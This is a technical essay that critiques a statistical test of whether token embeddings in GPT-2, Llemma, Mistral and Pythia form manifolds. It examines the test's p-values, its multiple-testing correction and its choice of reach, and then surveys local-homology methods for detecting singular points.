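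Two checks can help separate uneven density from a change of dimension. The first is to follow the curve past the break, where the slope returns to 1 on the line but settles at 2 on the disk with the wire. The second is to estimate the local dimension around the tokens that enter the ball just past the break. It matches the original token's if only the density changes, but differs if the ball has entered a stratum of different dimension. Both checks need enough tokens within the reach, which may not be available when the estimated dimension is high.

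### Who sets the reach, and how

The test requires a value for the reach to be set in advance, and Robinson and colleagues chose one by inspecting the volume-growth curves of a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that reach is difficult to estimate from data and that the true value may be smaller than theirs. They argue that any manifold that fits the data well would then have high curvature, though the reach could also be small because two parts of the manifold nearly touch.

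A rejection is therefore relative to the chosen value. It can count against manifolds with at least that reach, but not against all manifolds.

Choosing the reach from the curves also makes the test partly circular. For example, if most of the sampled curves have a knee at radius 3.9, an analyst who interprets it as a sign of folding will set the reach below 3.9, so the test won't examine the knee. Given the same data, an analyst who interprets the knee as a possible singularity will set the reach above 3.9, and the knee can then produce a rejection.

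The curves alone also cannot settle who is right, because the slope rises in both the folded sheet and the disk with the wire. In the sheet, the ball has touched another stretch of the same surface, while in the disk it has entered a different stratum. Choosing the reach on one group of tokens and testing another would help, though the groups would share many neighbors. It would be more informative to repeat the test with several values of the reach and report which rejections persist, since a rejection that survives at small radii is harder to explain by folding.

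### Whether the p-values are reliable

Each point on a volume-growth curve gives the number of tokens inside a ball, so it includes every token counted at the previous points. A chance shortage of tokens near the center therefore lowers every later count. If tokens are drawn independently at constant density, the random errors in the volumes of the balls that reach the 100th and 110th neighbors have a correlation of $\sqrt{100/110}$, or about 0.95.

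Ordinary regression assumes that the errors at different points are independent. For a line fitted to 50 successive counts over a narrow range of radii, the regression formula gives the slope a standard error of about 2 percent of the dimension, but the true standard error is about 15 percent. Comparing two such slopes with that formula would produce highly significant differences at most tokens by chance alone. This error can't fully affect the published test, which rejects the manifold null at only about one GPT-2 token in 700, but that low rate doesn't show that the test's p-values are accurate.

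The gaps between successive neighbors offer a way around the problem. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbor, then under the same assumptions the quantities

$$
k\log\frac{r_{k+1}}{r_k}
$$

are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. Comparing their averages on the two sides of a radius gives an exact test for a change in slope. With 50 gaps on each side, the slope has to change by a factor of about 1.9 to bring the p-value below 0.001. A rise from 10 to 15 would usually go undetected.

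The analyst must also fix the radius of the break in advance. If they search a curve for its sharpest break and then test that break without accounting for the search, the p-value will be too small, because the largest of many chance differences is nearly always larger than a typical one.

Testing a whole vocabulary raises the same issue on a larger scale. At a threshold of 0.001, 50,257 accurate tests on a perfectly regular space would produce about 50 false rejections, and Robinson and colleagues report 68 rejections for GPT-2. They state that their smallest reported p-values are corrected for multiple testing. If this correction covers only the several slope changes around one token, and not all the tokens in the vocabulary, most of the 68 could be due to chance, although the very smallest p-values could not.

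The tests at different tokens aren't independent. Nearby tokens share many of their neighbors, so a single dense group can affect the curves of many tokens. This makes the number of false rejections vary more, without changing its expected value. Several rejections close together may also reflect a single feature of the table.

All of these calculations assume that the tokens are independent draws, but a vocabulary isn't a random sample. An analyst can partly check the p-values by generating a table of the same size from a known manifold, choosing the reach in the same way, running the same software and counting the rejections. If far more than 1 in 1,000 tokens have p-values below 0.001, the p-values are too small even under ideal conditions. Repeating the simulation with uneven density would show how many rejections density alone can cause.

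### What a rejection establishes

Robinson and colleagues count both singular points and places of high curvature as irregularities. They state that rejecting the null doesn't establish any particular alternative, and that identifying the type of singularity requires a separate examination. In discussing limitations, however, they also say that rejecting regularity implies singularity, which is too strong because high curvature could also explain the rejection.

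The examples above show that boundaries and uneven density are also possible causes. An accurate p-value would make chance an unlikely explanation, but it wouldn't distinguish between the others. Even a significant increase in slope, the stronger of the two findings, can come from a dense group of tokens on an ordinary manifold.

Robinson and colleagues call a failure to reject uninformative. The test can miss a singular point, as it does in the book with three pages. Around a token on the book's spine, the slope is 2 at every radius, so more data would not help the test detect the singular point there.

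Around a token on one of the pages, at distance 1 from the spine, the slope is 2 until the ball reaches the spine. If the pages are at equal angles, the ball then starts to include two more pages at once, so the slope rises to about 2.6 before returning to 2. The test can therefore reject at regular tokens near the spine and miss the singular ones on it, so the share of tokens with rejections does not estimate the share of singular tokens.

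## What the tests found in four language models

Robinson and colleagues applied their test to every token in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B. The table below gives the results from the preprint of their paper. The three dimensions in each group are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile. The fiber bundle column counts rejections at small radii plus rejections at larger radii.

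| Model | Tokens | Dimension, small radii | Dimension, larger radii | Manifold rejections | Fiber bundle rejections | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 20 / 389 / 531 | 8 / 14 / 32 | 68 | 12 + 7 | $3\times10^{-8}$ |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 / 4,096 / 4,096 | 8 / 11 / 14 | 33 | 0 + 1 | $5\times10^{-9}$ |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 9 / 48 / 220 | 5 / 6 / 9 | 40 | 1 + 2 | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
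| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 2 / 108 / 235 | 2 / 5 / 145 | 54 | 0 + 0 | $2\times10^{-7}$ |

In the abstract of their 2025 NeurIPS paper, Robinson and colleagues write that "the null is frequently rejected". "Frequently" overstates the result, because the tests rejected the null hypothesis for 195 of about 164,500 tokens, or 0.12 percent. The share is between 0.10 and 0.14 percent in every model, close to the 0.1 percent that a threshold of 0.001 allows by chance, so many of the rejections may be false positives.

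### Which argument carries the claim about the whole table

The paper makes two arguments against the manifold hypothesis: that the local dimension varies across the embedding table, and that particular tokens fail the test. Robinson and colleagues base their conclusion about the whole table on the varying dimension, writing that none of the four token spaces is a manifold globally, "given non-constant local dimension".

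In principle, a single sound rejection could also refute the hypothesis for a whole table, provided that neither uneven density nor an edge caused it. But a handful of rejections could be due to chance, so it makes sense to rely on differences in dimension instead. The new test doesn't address those differences, because it compares slopes at different radii around one token, and nothing else in the paper tests whether the dimension differs between tokens. The claim about the whole table is therefore essentially the 2024 argument with new estimates. That argument still doesn't exclude separate manifolds of different dimensions, and Quemy's run without the short vectors removed the highest GPT-2 estimates.

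The best evidence that dimension really varies between tokens is its distribution in GPT-2, which has at least three peaks. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues label the lowest peak with numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions. The next peak consists of single English words, and the highest consists mostly of word fragments. Sampling error wouldn't separate tokens by type, but differences in density could, since months and numbers have many closely related tokens and an obscure fragment may have none.

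How much the dimension varies also depends on the method. In the 2024 study, the estimated dimensions for the middle half of Llemma's non-numeric tokens had a range of 1.8. In the 2025 study, the range at larger radii was 6, although the median barely changed. For Mistral, the range grew from 0.9 to 4. Both studies used the same embeddings, and the 2024 figures leave out too few numeric tokens to matter, so much of the later spread must come from how the slopes were fitted.

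### How Llemma's dimension went from 10.5 to 4,096

The choice of radius affects the medians even more. This table gives the 2024 study's medians for non-numeric tokens and the number of neighbors at which each fit began.

| Model | 2024 fit begins at | 2024 median | 2025 median, small radii | 2025 median, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 neighbors | 498 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 100 neighbors | 10.5 | 4,096 | 11 |
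| Mistral 7B | 150 neighbors | 5.64 | 48 | 6 |

The 2024 medians for Llemma and Mistral agree with the 2025 values at larger radii, but the 2024 median for GPT-2 is much closer to the 2025 value at small radii. The 2024 study therefore compared the inner part of GPT-2's curves with the outer part of the other two models' curves. It reported a far higher dimension for GPT-2 than for Llemma, but when both are measured at small radii, Llemma's dimension is higher, and at larger radii the two are nearly equal.

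All three of Llemma's quartiles at small radii equal 4,096, the number of coordinates, which suggests that the software caps steeper slopes at that value. At a slope of 4,096, the radius grows by only 0.06 percent as the number of neighbors rises from 10 to 100, compared with 23 percent at a slope of 11.

The 2025 small-radius estimate evidently includes the nearly vertical start of Llemma's curves, which the 2024 study left out. The figure of 4,096 is far above the slope of about 300 for random vectors, so it doesn't mean tokens fill the space in every direction.

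The local dimension of Llemma's tokens depends on the range of radii used to estimate it. It is about 11 over one range and has no meaningful estimate over another.

### Large changes that the test does not reject

These medians also make it unclear why the test rejects at only 33 of Llemma's tokens. At least three quarters of the tokens have a dimension of 4,096 at small radii, and at least three quarters have a dimension of 14 or less at larger radii, so at least half have both. A drop from 4,096 to 14 or less violates the manifold null, so the test should reject at about 16,000 tokens.

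According to the poster by Robinson and colleagues, the quartiles cover only tokens where the test did not reject the manifold hypothesis. The huge drops therefore occur at tokens that passed the test.

Such a drop should be easy to detect. If tokens were evenly spread and drawn independently, the exact test based on gaps between successive neighbors would give a p-value below 0.001 with only two gaps on each side of the break. The published test must either assign a very large error to the small-radius slope or compare different parts of the curve from those used to calculate the quartiles. Either way, the rejected tokens aren't simply the ones where the estimated dimension changes most.

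### How many rejections chance would produce

If the p-values are accurate but unadjusted, and the null hypothesis is true at every token, 0.1 percent of tokens should have p-values below 0.001 and 0.01 percent should have p-values below 0.0001. Robinson and colleagues list the p-value of every rejection, so readers can compare the number of tokens below each threshold with the number expected by chance.

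The last two columns use a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This correction is strict, but it is valid even when the tests depend on one another, as they do for tokens with shared neighbors.

| Model | Below 0.001 | Expected by chance | Below 0.0001 | Expected by chance | Smallest p-value after correction | Tokens below 0.05 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
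| GPT-2 | 68 | 50 | 11 | 5.0 | 0.0014 | 2 |
| Llemma 7B | 33 | 32 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.00014 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.0077 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54 | 50 | 12 | 5.0 | 0.0081 | 1 |

At the paper's threshold, chance accounts for about 165 of the 195 rejections. Llemma and Pythia have almost exactly the number expected by chance. GPT-2 has 18 more than expected. If the tests were independent, an excess that large would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. Shared neighbors make the count more variable, so the true probability is probably higher.

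However, 48 p-values fall below the stricter threshold of 0.0001, compared with about 16 expected, and every model has more than expected. Seven tokens remain significant at 0.05 after correction: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2; "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma; "CV" in Mistral; and "psychotic" in Pythia. At the paper's own threshold of 0.001, only "clojure" remains significant after correction.

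The study may have run more tests than there are tokens. In GPT-2's list of 68 rows, "laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice with different p-values, apparently because their curves change slope twice. If the study tested two changes at every token, chance would produce about 330 rejections across the four models, well above the 195 observed. Only Llemma would still have clearly more p-values below 0.0001 than expected. Five tokens would remain significant at 0.05, with at least one in each model.

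### What the authors' correction covers

All of this depends on which tests Robinson and colleagues included in their own correction for multiple testing, and they don't say. The corrected values in their summary also appear in the token lists, apart from rounding, so any correction must apply to the lists too.

If the correction covers the whole vocabulary and the original p-values were accurate, chance is unlikely to explain any of the 195 rejections, and each model contains dozens of irregular neighborhoods. GPT-2's weakest rejection, "youngster", has a reported p-value of 0.000987, which would have been about 0.00000002 before a Bonferroni correction.

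If the correction covers only the slope changes around one token, or if there was no correction, the calculation in the table applies, and only a few tokens per model provide strong evidence.

The lists suggest that the study used the narrower correction. For p-values between 0.0005 and 0.001, where chance matters most, GPT-2 has 24 rejections, Mistral 16 and Pythia 21, compared with the 25, 16 and 25 expected by chance if the p-values were unadjusted. If the study had corrected for the whole vocabulary, there would be no reason for the counts to match so well. Llemma is an exception, with 5 rejections compared with an expected 16. Its p-values may be conservative, or the study may have tested fewer of its tokens.

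A histogram of every p-value in one model would probably settle the matter. After a Bonferroni correction for the whole vocabulary, nearly all the values would be 1.

### Nearly all the changes are decreases

Only 23 of the 195 rejections are increases in slope, which also count against the fiber bundle null. The other 172 are decreases, which a boundary alone can produce.

This imbalance is hard to explain by chance. If the true slope were constant around every token and the test treated increases and decreases alike, random errors should produce about as many of each. Pythia has 54 decreases and no increases, which would be like tossing 54 heads in a row.

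A better explanation is that most curves flatten, as the medians suggest, and that the test detects this at only a few tokens. If so, the calculation for a constant slope is too simple, and many of the decreases may be real. But the rejected tokens need not differ much from the thousands of others whose curves also flatten, because a hub, the edge of a cluster or a boundary could flatten all of them.

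The evidence against a fiber bundle is much weaker than the evidence against a manifold. Robinson and colleagues conclude that three of the four token spaces can't be fiber bundles with large reach. For Llemma, this conclusion depends on a single token, "pax" (p = 0.00024). Mistral has three such tokens, the strongest of which is "monitor" (p = 0.000077). None of these four tokens remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for vocabulary size, and in GPT-2 only "Xan" does. Unless Robinson and colleagues had already corrected for the whole vocabulary, their claim about fiber bundles depends on that one word fragment in GPT-2.

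The two tokens listed twice, "laughable" and "Thankfully", also suggest a reason for caution. For both, the slope rises at the smaller radius and apparently falls at the larger one. The same pattern occurs when a ball reaches a dense group of tokens and then grows past it, with no change of dimension.

### What kinds of tokens the test rejects

Robinson and colleagues report that the irregular tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the start of a word, while those in Pythia are nearly all fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own. In Llemma and Mistral, they report a mixture of word beginnings and fragments.

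The lists fit these descriptions poorly. Only 45 of GPT-2's 68 rows have the note "Must start a word", and the other 23 include "chemist", "Disney", "uddled" and "otally". About half of Pythia's list consists of complete words and names, such as "Hebrew", "reasonable", "chairman" and "Austria".

Even an accurate description would need a comparison with the rest of the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer usually stores a word together with the space before it, and such tokens make up more than half of the vocabulary, so a random selection of 68 tokens would also be mostly word beginnings. The paper gives no figure for the whole vocabulary, so 45 out of 68 may be ordinary.

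The same problem affects the comparison between models. The paper attributes the different irregular tokens in Llemma and Mistral to training. Their lists have no readable token in common, but two random selections of 33 and 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would share only 0.04 tokens on average. Different training could produce separate lists, and so could false rejections. (Across all four models, the only readable token on two lists is "assumes", in GPT-2 and Mistral.)

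The paper also plots the embeddings around "ember" in Mistral, using principal component analysis to reduce 4,096 coordinates to three. Robinson and colleagues identify possible cusps at "ember" and "P", and possible pinch points at ":" and "ly". Only "ember" is on the list of 40 rejections. The plot can't establish the other three, because a projection can create sharp points on a smooth surface and bring distant parts together.

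### Whether multiple meanings explain the rejections

Robinson and colleagues suggest that some of the irregularities come from tokens with several meanings, an idea they take from Jakubowski and colleagues' work on older word embeddings. Their examples are tokens for which the test rejects the fiber bundle null hypothesis. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "wins" can also be the start of "winsome". The fragment "aunder" can be part of "launder", which means one thing for clothes and another for money.

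This explanation seems to exclude few tokens. Many English words can be both nouns and verbs, and almost any short fragment can become several unrelated words when letters are added. The list also includes "laughable", "nuance" and "Thankfully", which have little ambiguity.

The paper doesn't test the explanation against a base rate. A test could match each rejected token with several others that have a similar frequency and length and the same kind of opening. Frequency matters because common words tend to have more meanings. Raters who don't know which tokens were rejected could then judge how many in each group have several distinct meanings. The test would be weak for GPT-2, which has only 19 fiber bundle rejections. If half of the comparison tokens had several meanings, at least 14 of the 19 rejected tokens would need to have several for the difference to be significant at 0.05, even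 in a one-sided test.

Robinson and colleagues also state that fiber bundle rejections are more frequent at larger radii than at small ones, which they consider consistent with multiple meanings. Overall, however, they counted 13 rejections at small radii and 10 at larger ones. Larger radii had more rejections in Llemma and Mistral, but only by 1 to 0 and 2 to 1.

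## Detecting singular points with local homology and related methods

When the slope-change test rejects at a token, it doesn't identify what is irregular there, and it can't detect the spine of a three-page book. Local homology can help with both problems. It describes algebraically how a space is connected immediately around a point, and it depends on the shape of the neighborhood, not on how quickly the number of tokens in a ball grows with its radius.

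### Counting on a small sphere

A small circle around an ordinary point of a curve meets the curve twice. A small circle around a three-way junction meets it three times, one around a crossing four times, and one around an endpoint once. Subtracting 1 from each count gives the rank of the first relative homology group at that point, so the ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 0.

In higher dimensions, a small sphere replaces the circle. The part of the space that lies on the sphere is the point's link. Homology counts the features of the link by degree: separate pieces in degree 0, independent loops in degree 1, enclosed cavities in degree 2, and so on. von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2022), in *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*, derive the standard formula that connects the link with the local homology of a space $X$ at a point $x$:

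$$H_i(X,X\setminus x)\cong\tilde H_{i-1}(\operatorname{Lk}(x)).$$

The tilde means that the count in degree 0 leaves out one piece, so the curve examples subtract 1. On a $d$-dimensional manifold, the link is a sphere of dimension $d-1$, so the local homology has rank 1 in degree $d$ and rank 0 in every other degree.

| Point | Link | Rank in degree 1 | Rank in degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary point of a curve | Two points | 1 | 0 |
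| Three-way junction | Three points | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary point of a sheet | A circle | 0 | 1 |
| Edge of a sheet | A half-circle | 0 | 0 |
| Spine of the three-page book | Three half-circles with shared ends | 0 | 2 |
| Two cones tip to tip | Two circles | 1 | 2 |
| Joint of the disk and the wire | A half-circle and a point | 1 | 0 |

At the spine, any two of the half-circles form a loop. Each of the three loops is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 2. Two planes that cross along a line produce four half-circles and a rank of 3.

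### Singular and sharp points that look ordinary

Where the wire meets the rim of the disk, the joint has the same ranks as an ordinary point of a curve. Its link is a half-circle and a point, which has the same homology as two points because a half-circle can shrink to a point without changing its homology. The joint is still singular, and nearby points reveal this because the ranks inside the disk differ from those on the wire. If the wire meets the disk away from the rim, the link is a circle and a point, both ranks are 1, and the joint's own ranks show that it is singular.

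Local homology also does not detect sharpness. A small sphere centered on a crease in a sheet, or on the tip of a cone, meets the surface in one closed curve, as it would at a smooth point. Similarly, a small circle centered on the cusp of $y^2=x^3$ meets the curve twice, as it would at a smooth point. These points violate only the smooth version of the manifold hypothesis.

From dimension 4 upward, some singular points also have a link with the homology of a sphere that isn't a sphere. One example is the tip of a cone over the Poincaré sphere, a three-dimensional space with the same homology as the ordinary 3-sphere. Unusual local homology ranks therefore prove that a point is singular or on a boundary, but some singular points have the same ranks as regular ones.

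*From Samples to Persistent Stratified Homotopy Types* (2022) gives a condition under which local homology is enough to determine the strata. Suppose a space has two strata that satisfy Whitney's conditions. If the local homology at every point of the lower-dimensional stratum differs from the local homology at an ordinary point of the other stratum, then only one division into two strata keeps the local homology constant along each. The book meets this condition if we ignore its outer edges.

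### From a finite sample to a link

With a finite sample, the radius of the sphere can't shrink to zero. A common substitute for the link is an annulus, the set of data points whose distance from the chosen point is between $r$ and $s$.

The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale $t$ connects the points of the annulus by joining every group whose pairwise distances are all at most $t$. Pairs become edges, triples become triangles, and larger groups become higher-dimensional simplices. The points are all separate when $t is very small and form one solid lump when it is very large. Persistent homology represents each piece, loop or cavity as a bar running from the scale where it appears to the scale where it disappears. Long bars probably reflect the shape of the space, while short ones usually come from gaps in the sample.

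Suppose two straight lines cross at right angles, with data points every 0.1 along each, and the annulus around the crossing has inner radius 0.5 and outer radius 1. At $t=0.1$ the points join into four pieces, one per arm. The pieces stay separate until $t$ reaches 0.71, the distance between the inner ends of neighboring arms. Three bars therefore end at 0.71 and one never ends, which gives the correct rank of 3.

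If the lines cross at 10 degrees instead, the inner ends of the closest arms are 0.087 apart. The four arms merge into two pieces before the points along any one arm have joined, so the crossing looks like an ordinary point of a curve. A wider annulus would separate the arms, provided the lines stay straight that far out and nothing else falls inside the annulus.

Stolz, Tanner and colleagues (2019), in *Geometric anomaly detection in data*, turned this into a rule for data near surfaces of a known dimension $k$. They count the bars in degree $k-1$ that are longer than $s-r$. No such bar indicates a boundary, one bar an ordinary point, and two or more an intersection. (They work with cohomology, which has the same ranks.)

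The main example is the set of shapes that the ring of eight carbon atoms in cyclo-octane can take. Each shape is a point with 24 coordinates, three per carbon atom. Earlier work had found that these shapes form a sphere and a Klein bottle (a closed surface with only one side) that meet along two circles. With 6,040 shapes and an annulus with radii 0.25 and 0.4, the points with more than one long bar clustered around those circles. With 5,456 points from a surface in ordinary space, the rule also found the four lines where the surface passes through itself. The method doesn't need a data point exactly on the singularity, which matters for a fixed vocabulary. But it needs the dimension in advance, and it uses the same two radii everywhere.

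### Grouping points into strata

*Inferring Local Homology from Sampled Stratified Spaces* (Bendich, Cohen-Steiner and colleagues, 2007) had already shown how to estimate local homology from a possibly noisy sample. The method varies the neighborhood of a point continuously and tracks how the persistent homology changes. The result is provably correct if the sample is dense enough. The running time is at most cubic in the size of the Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining points into simplices. In $D$ dimensions, the number of simplices can grow roughly as the number of points to the power $D/2$, so the method is impractical for embeddings with 768 dimensions.

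Two points can have the same local homology ranks but belong to different strata, so the ranks alone don't divide a sample into strata. In *Towards Stratification Learning through Homology Inference*, Bendich, Wang and Mukherjee (2010) therefore compare neighborhoods directly. They draw a ball of radius $r$ around each of two nearby points $p$ and $q$, and map the local homology in each ball to that of the overlap by discarding everything outside it. If neither map loses a feature or misses one in the overlap, the points have the same local structure at radius $r$. When two lines cross, for example, the ball around a point close to the crossing has rank 3, but its overlap with a ball farther along an arm can have rank 1. The map to the overlap then loses two features, so the two points have different local structure at that radius.

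The algorithm links every pair of points that match and proposes each connected group as a stratum. Local homology is constant along each true stratum, but points in different strata can also have the same local homology. For example, the algorithm would group the joint of the disk and the wire with the wire. A mismatch is therefore stronger evidence that two points lie in different strata than a match is that they lie in the same one.

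The comparison is guaranteed to be correct if every point of the space lies within $\varepsilon$ of a data point, every data point lies within $\varepsilon$ of the space, and $\rho\ge3\varepsilon$. Here $\rho$ is the smallest amount of thickening of the space that changes the homology of a ball or of the overlap. In one of the paper's examples, $\rho$ is 8.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2.8, so the sample barely meets the condition, with $3\varepsilon=8.4$.

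For random samples, the comparison at $p$ and $q$ is correct with probability above $1-\xi$ if the number of points satisfies

$$n\ge\frac{1}{v(\rho)}\left(\log\frac{1}{v(\rho)}+\log\frac1\xi\right),$$

where $v(\rho)$ is the smallest share of the space's volume that any ball of radius $\rho/24$ around one of its points contains. The sampling scheme must also cover every stratum. If a line pierces a sheet, uniform sampling by area would never choose a point on the line, so the paper either thickens the whole space slightly or gives each maximal stratum an equal share of the sample. No one designed a vocabulary to do either.

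Bendich and colleagues call the algorithm brittle because a single false link can merge two strata. They suggest instead using methods that split a network at its weakest connections. Their simulations cover only a cross, a plane with a line through it, and two crossing planes, with points on regular grids and $\varepsilon$ known.

### Scores at several radii

An annulus of fixed size can be too wide in one part of a data set and nearly empty in another, so von Rohrscheidt and Rieck adjust its size to the local density. By default, the inner radius ranges from the distance to a point's nearest neighbor to the distance to its 16th, and the outer radius ranges from the distance to the 16th neighbor to the distance to the 50th.

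For every pair of radii on a grid, the method compares the annulus around the point with a random sample of the same size from a flat annulus of the estimated dimension $n$. It pairs the bars in degree $n-1$ from one with those from the other, or matches them with bars of length zero, so that the largest mismatch is as small as possible. The point's Euclidicity is the average of this mismatch over the grid, which is low for flat neighborhoods and high for singular ones. If the estimate of $n$ is wrong, the method compares the annulus with the wrong shape.

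The annuli also give a dimension estimate, which is the largest $i$ for which some annulus has a feature in degree $i-1$. On a sphere joined to a circle at one point, this estimate averaged 1.95 over the sphere with a standard deviation of 0.06, while TwoNN averaged 1.90 with a standard deviation of 0.36.

To test the score, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck joined two spheres at a point and compared that point with 50 others chosen at random. The shared point clearly had the highest Euclidicity in each dimension they tested, using 20,000 sample points in dimension 2, 200,000 in dimension 3 and 2 million in dimension 4. Scores at the regular points still varied widely, so they recommend a continuous score over a yes-or-no decision. In von Rohrscheidt and Rieck's comparison, the method of Stolz and colleagues, which uses a single scale, gave high scores to many regular points.

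Their results for real data are harder to interpret. On images of handwritten digits, they assumed dimension 10 and again used 50 neighbors. The average normalized score was 0.39 for images that a simple classifier got wrong and 0.33 for those it got right. Fifty points are very few for outlining a nine-dimensional sphere, so the difference may reflect unusual handwriting more than singular points. The paper describes the score as a measure of geometric complexity.

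### Comparing a neighborhood with a flat disk

*HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023) tests for singular points without using homology. It applies principal component analysis to the data points in a small ball and keeps only the directions that explain a chosen share of the variance, such as 80 percent. It then measures how far the projected points are from a uniform distribution over a flat disk whose dimension is the number of directions kept. A large difference gives a small p-value.

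At a crossing of two lines, for example, the analysis keeps two dimensions, but the data fill only a thin cross in the disk. The method also flags sharp corners and cone tips, which local homology misses. It found both circles in the cyclo-octane data in 5 seconds on an ordinary laptop. According to Lim and colleagues, the method of Stolz and colleagues needed at least several hours of parallel processing.

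The drawback is that the method defines "singular" more broadly. It counts boundaries and any departure from uniform density, so it shares the slope-change test's main weakness. Among the digit images, irregular handwriting scored highest. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similar images nearby, which reflects density as much as shape. Homology is less sensitive to density, because doubling the number of points on one side of an annulus adds no loop as long as the other side remains well covered.

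Their theorem covers two smooth manifolds of the same dimension that cross at an angle, given a large enough uniform sample. Points very close to the crossing get high scores and points far from it get low ones. Between them is a zone where the theorem doesn't determine the score, and the width of this zone is proportional to the radius of the ball. The theorem doesn't cover strata of different dimensions, which is the structure usually claimed for token embeddings.

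Lim and colleagues also use the p-values to test a whole data set for singularities. On a manifold, the p-values should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while singularities should produce an excess near 0. With 8,000 points per set, one measure of that excess perfectly separated synthetic manifolds from synthetic stratified spaces. Two general tests of uniformity did much worse. However, an uneven space without singularities could produce the same excess.

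### Why these methods need a small local dimension

The computation needed for homology grows quickly with the local dimension $d$. To detect the sphere of dimension $d-1$ around an ordinary point, a program may have to consider every group of $d+1$ points in the annulus. Lim and colleagues estimate that this can take on the order of $k^{3d+3}$ steps for $k$ neighbors, compared with $k^2D$ for their own test, where $D$ is the number of coordinates.

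The table shows how the requirements grow. A Vietoris–Rips complex needs at least $2d$ points to form the sphere, one at each end of $d$ axes, and random points rarely fall in this arrangement. The last column applies the sampling formula of Bendich and colleagues to a solid ball of radius 1, with $\rho=1$ and 95 percent confidence. This value of $\rho$ is generous because it equals the radius of the whole space.

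| Local dimension | Fewest neighbors that can form the sphere | Groups of $d+1$ among 50 neighbors | Sample size in the guarantee, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 19,600 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 million | 150 million |
| 10 | 20 | 37 billion | $2\times10^{15}$ |
| 14 | 28 | 2.3 trillion | $10^{21}$ |

The guarantee is a worst-case result, and far smaller samples can work. But coordinates in a 14-dimensional neighborhood have 16,384 possible sign combinations, so 50 neighbors leave more than 99 percent of them empty. Projecting the embeddings to fewer coordinates reduces $D$, but it can reduce $d$ only by destroying the structure.

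The bar for a sphere also gets shorter in higher dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, it ends when $t$ reaches $\sqrt{2(d+1)/d}$, even if the sample is perfect. That is 1.73 for $d=2$ and 1.46 for $d=14$. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so a modest sample barely connects before the bar ends. In simulations by Lim and colleagues, the bar started later and became shorter as the dimension rose. A rule that counts only long bars would then dismiss the true sphere as noise and fail to recognize an ordinary point.

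In statistics, *A computational approach to maximum likelihood thresholds for colored Gaussian graphical models* (2026) uses an annulus around each point to decide whether the point lies inside a region or on its boundary. It skips any point with fewer than 4 neighbors in its annulus and computes homology only up to degree 2, to reduce computation.

The first step with an embedding table is to deal with any hub of short vectors. If all of a token's near neighbors belong to the hub, they form a tight clump in one direction. The annulus then has the homology of a single point, so the rule of Stolz and colleagues labels the token a boundary point. Near-copies, such as the same word with and without a capital letter, can create smaller clumps.

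The radii have to be large enough for the data to cover the annulus well and small enough to exclude other parts of the space. Both conditions can be met in low dimensions, but the range of suitable radii narrows as the dimension rises. Between the 16th and the 50th neighbor, the distance grows by about 77 percent if the local dimension is 2, but by only 8 percent if it is 14. A sensible approach is to start with 50 neighbors, repeat the calculation with 100 and 200, and keep only the tokens that stand out each time.

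Simulated data can reveal false alarms here, as with the slope-change test. If the procedure flags 1 percent of the points in a simulated space with no singular points, then about 500 flags in GPT-2's vocabulary would not be evidence of singular points. Adding a known crossing to the simulated data tests whether the method can detect one.

By these standards, most tokens in the four models that Robinson and colleagues tested are poor candidates. Mistral 7B's vocabulary is the most promising as a whole, with a median dimension of 6 at larger radii. Small groups such as numbers or months may have a low enough dimension in other models, but they contain few tokens.

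### Word meanings and the 2020 study

Counting the connected pieces of a link requires only degree-0 homology, which takes little computation in any dimension. This count is enough to detect the singular points of the pinched manifold that Jakubowski and colleagues proposed, because a point that joins several meanings should have a link with several pieces. It would not detect a structure like the book's spine.

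They trained their context-free vectors with fastText, an older method, on a collection with 65 million word occurrences and 127,151 different words. Their score, topological polysemy, takes these steps:

1. Scale every word vector to length 1.
2. Find the 50 nearest neighbors of the word, leaving out the word itself.
3. Replace each neighbor by its direction as seen from the word.
4. Compute the degree-0 bars of these 50 directions and add up half of their lengths.

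The main comparison used 100 words from a 2010 competition on word senses, for which human judges had determined the number of meanings. The correlation between the score and that number was 0.424. With so few words, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.57. The result depends on the neighborhood size:

| Score compared with | Words | 10 neighbors | 40 neighbors | 50 neighbors | 60 neighbors | 100 neighbors |
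|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings according to judges | 100 | −0.001 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.414 | 0.333 |
| Meanings in WordNet | 62,049 | 0.122 | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Word frequency | 127,151 | 0.002 | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.008 | −0.013 |

The correlation with WordNet, a dictionary database that divides meanings very finely, is much weaker. At 50 neighbors, the score accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. The best neighborhood size also differs between the two comparisons, since the correlation with WordNet is highest at 10 neighbors, where the correlation with the judges' count is zero. Jakubowski and colleagues attribute the weak WordNet correlation to the database's fine distinctions and to their small training collection.

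The last row is the control for frequency. Its near-zero values make it unlikely that the score merely tracks frequency across the vocabulary. They leave that possibility open for the 100 competition words, where a correlation that holds frequency constant would have been more convincing.

A more serious difficulty is that the score doesn't measure the number of pieces. In degree 0, the bars end at the distances where pieces merge, and these distances are the link lengths of the shortest tree that connects all the points. The score is therefore half the length of that tree. Fifty directions in two tight groups, with links of 0.1 inside each group and the groups at right angles, would score only about 3, even though they indicate a clear pinch point. Fifty directions all at right angles to one another, with no groups, would score about 35.

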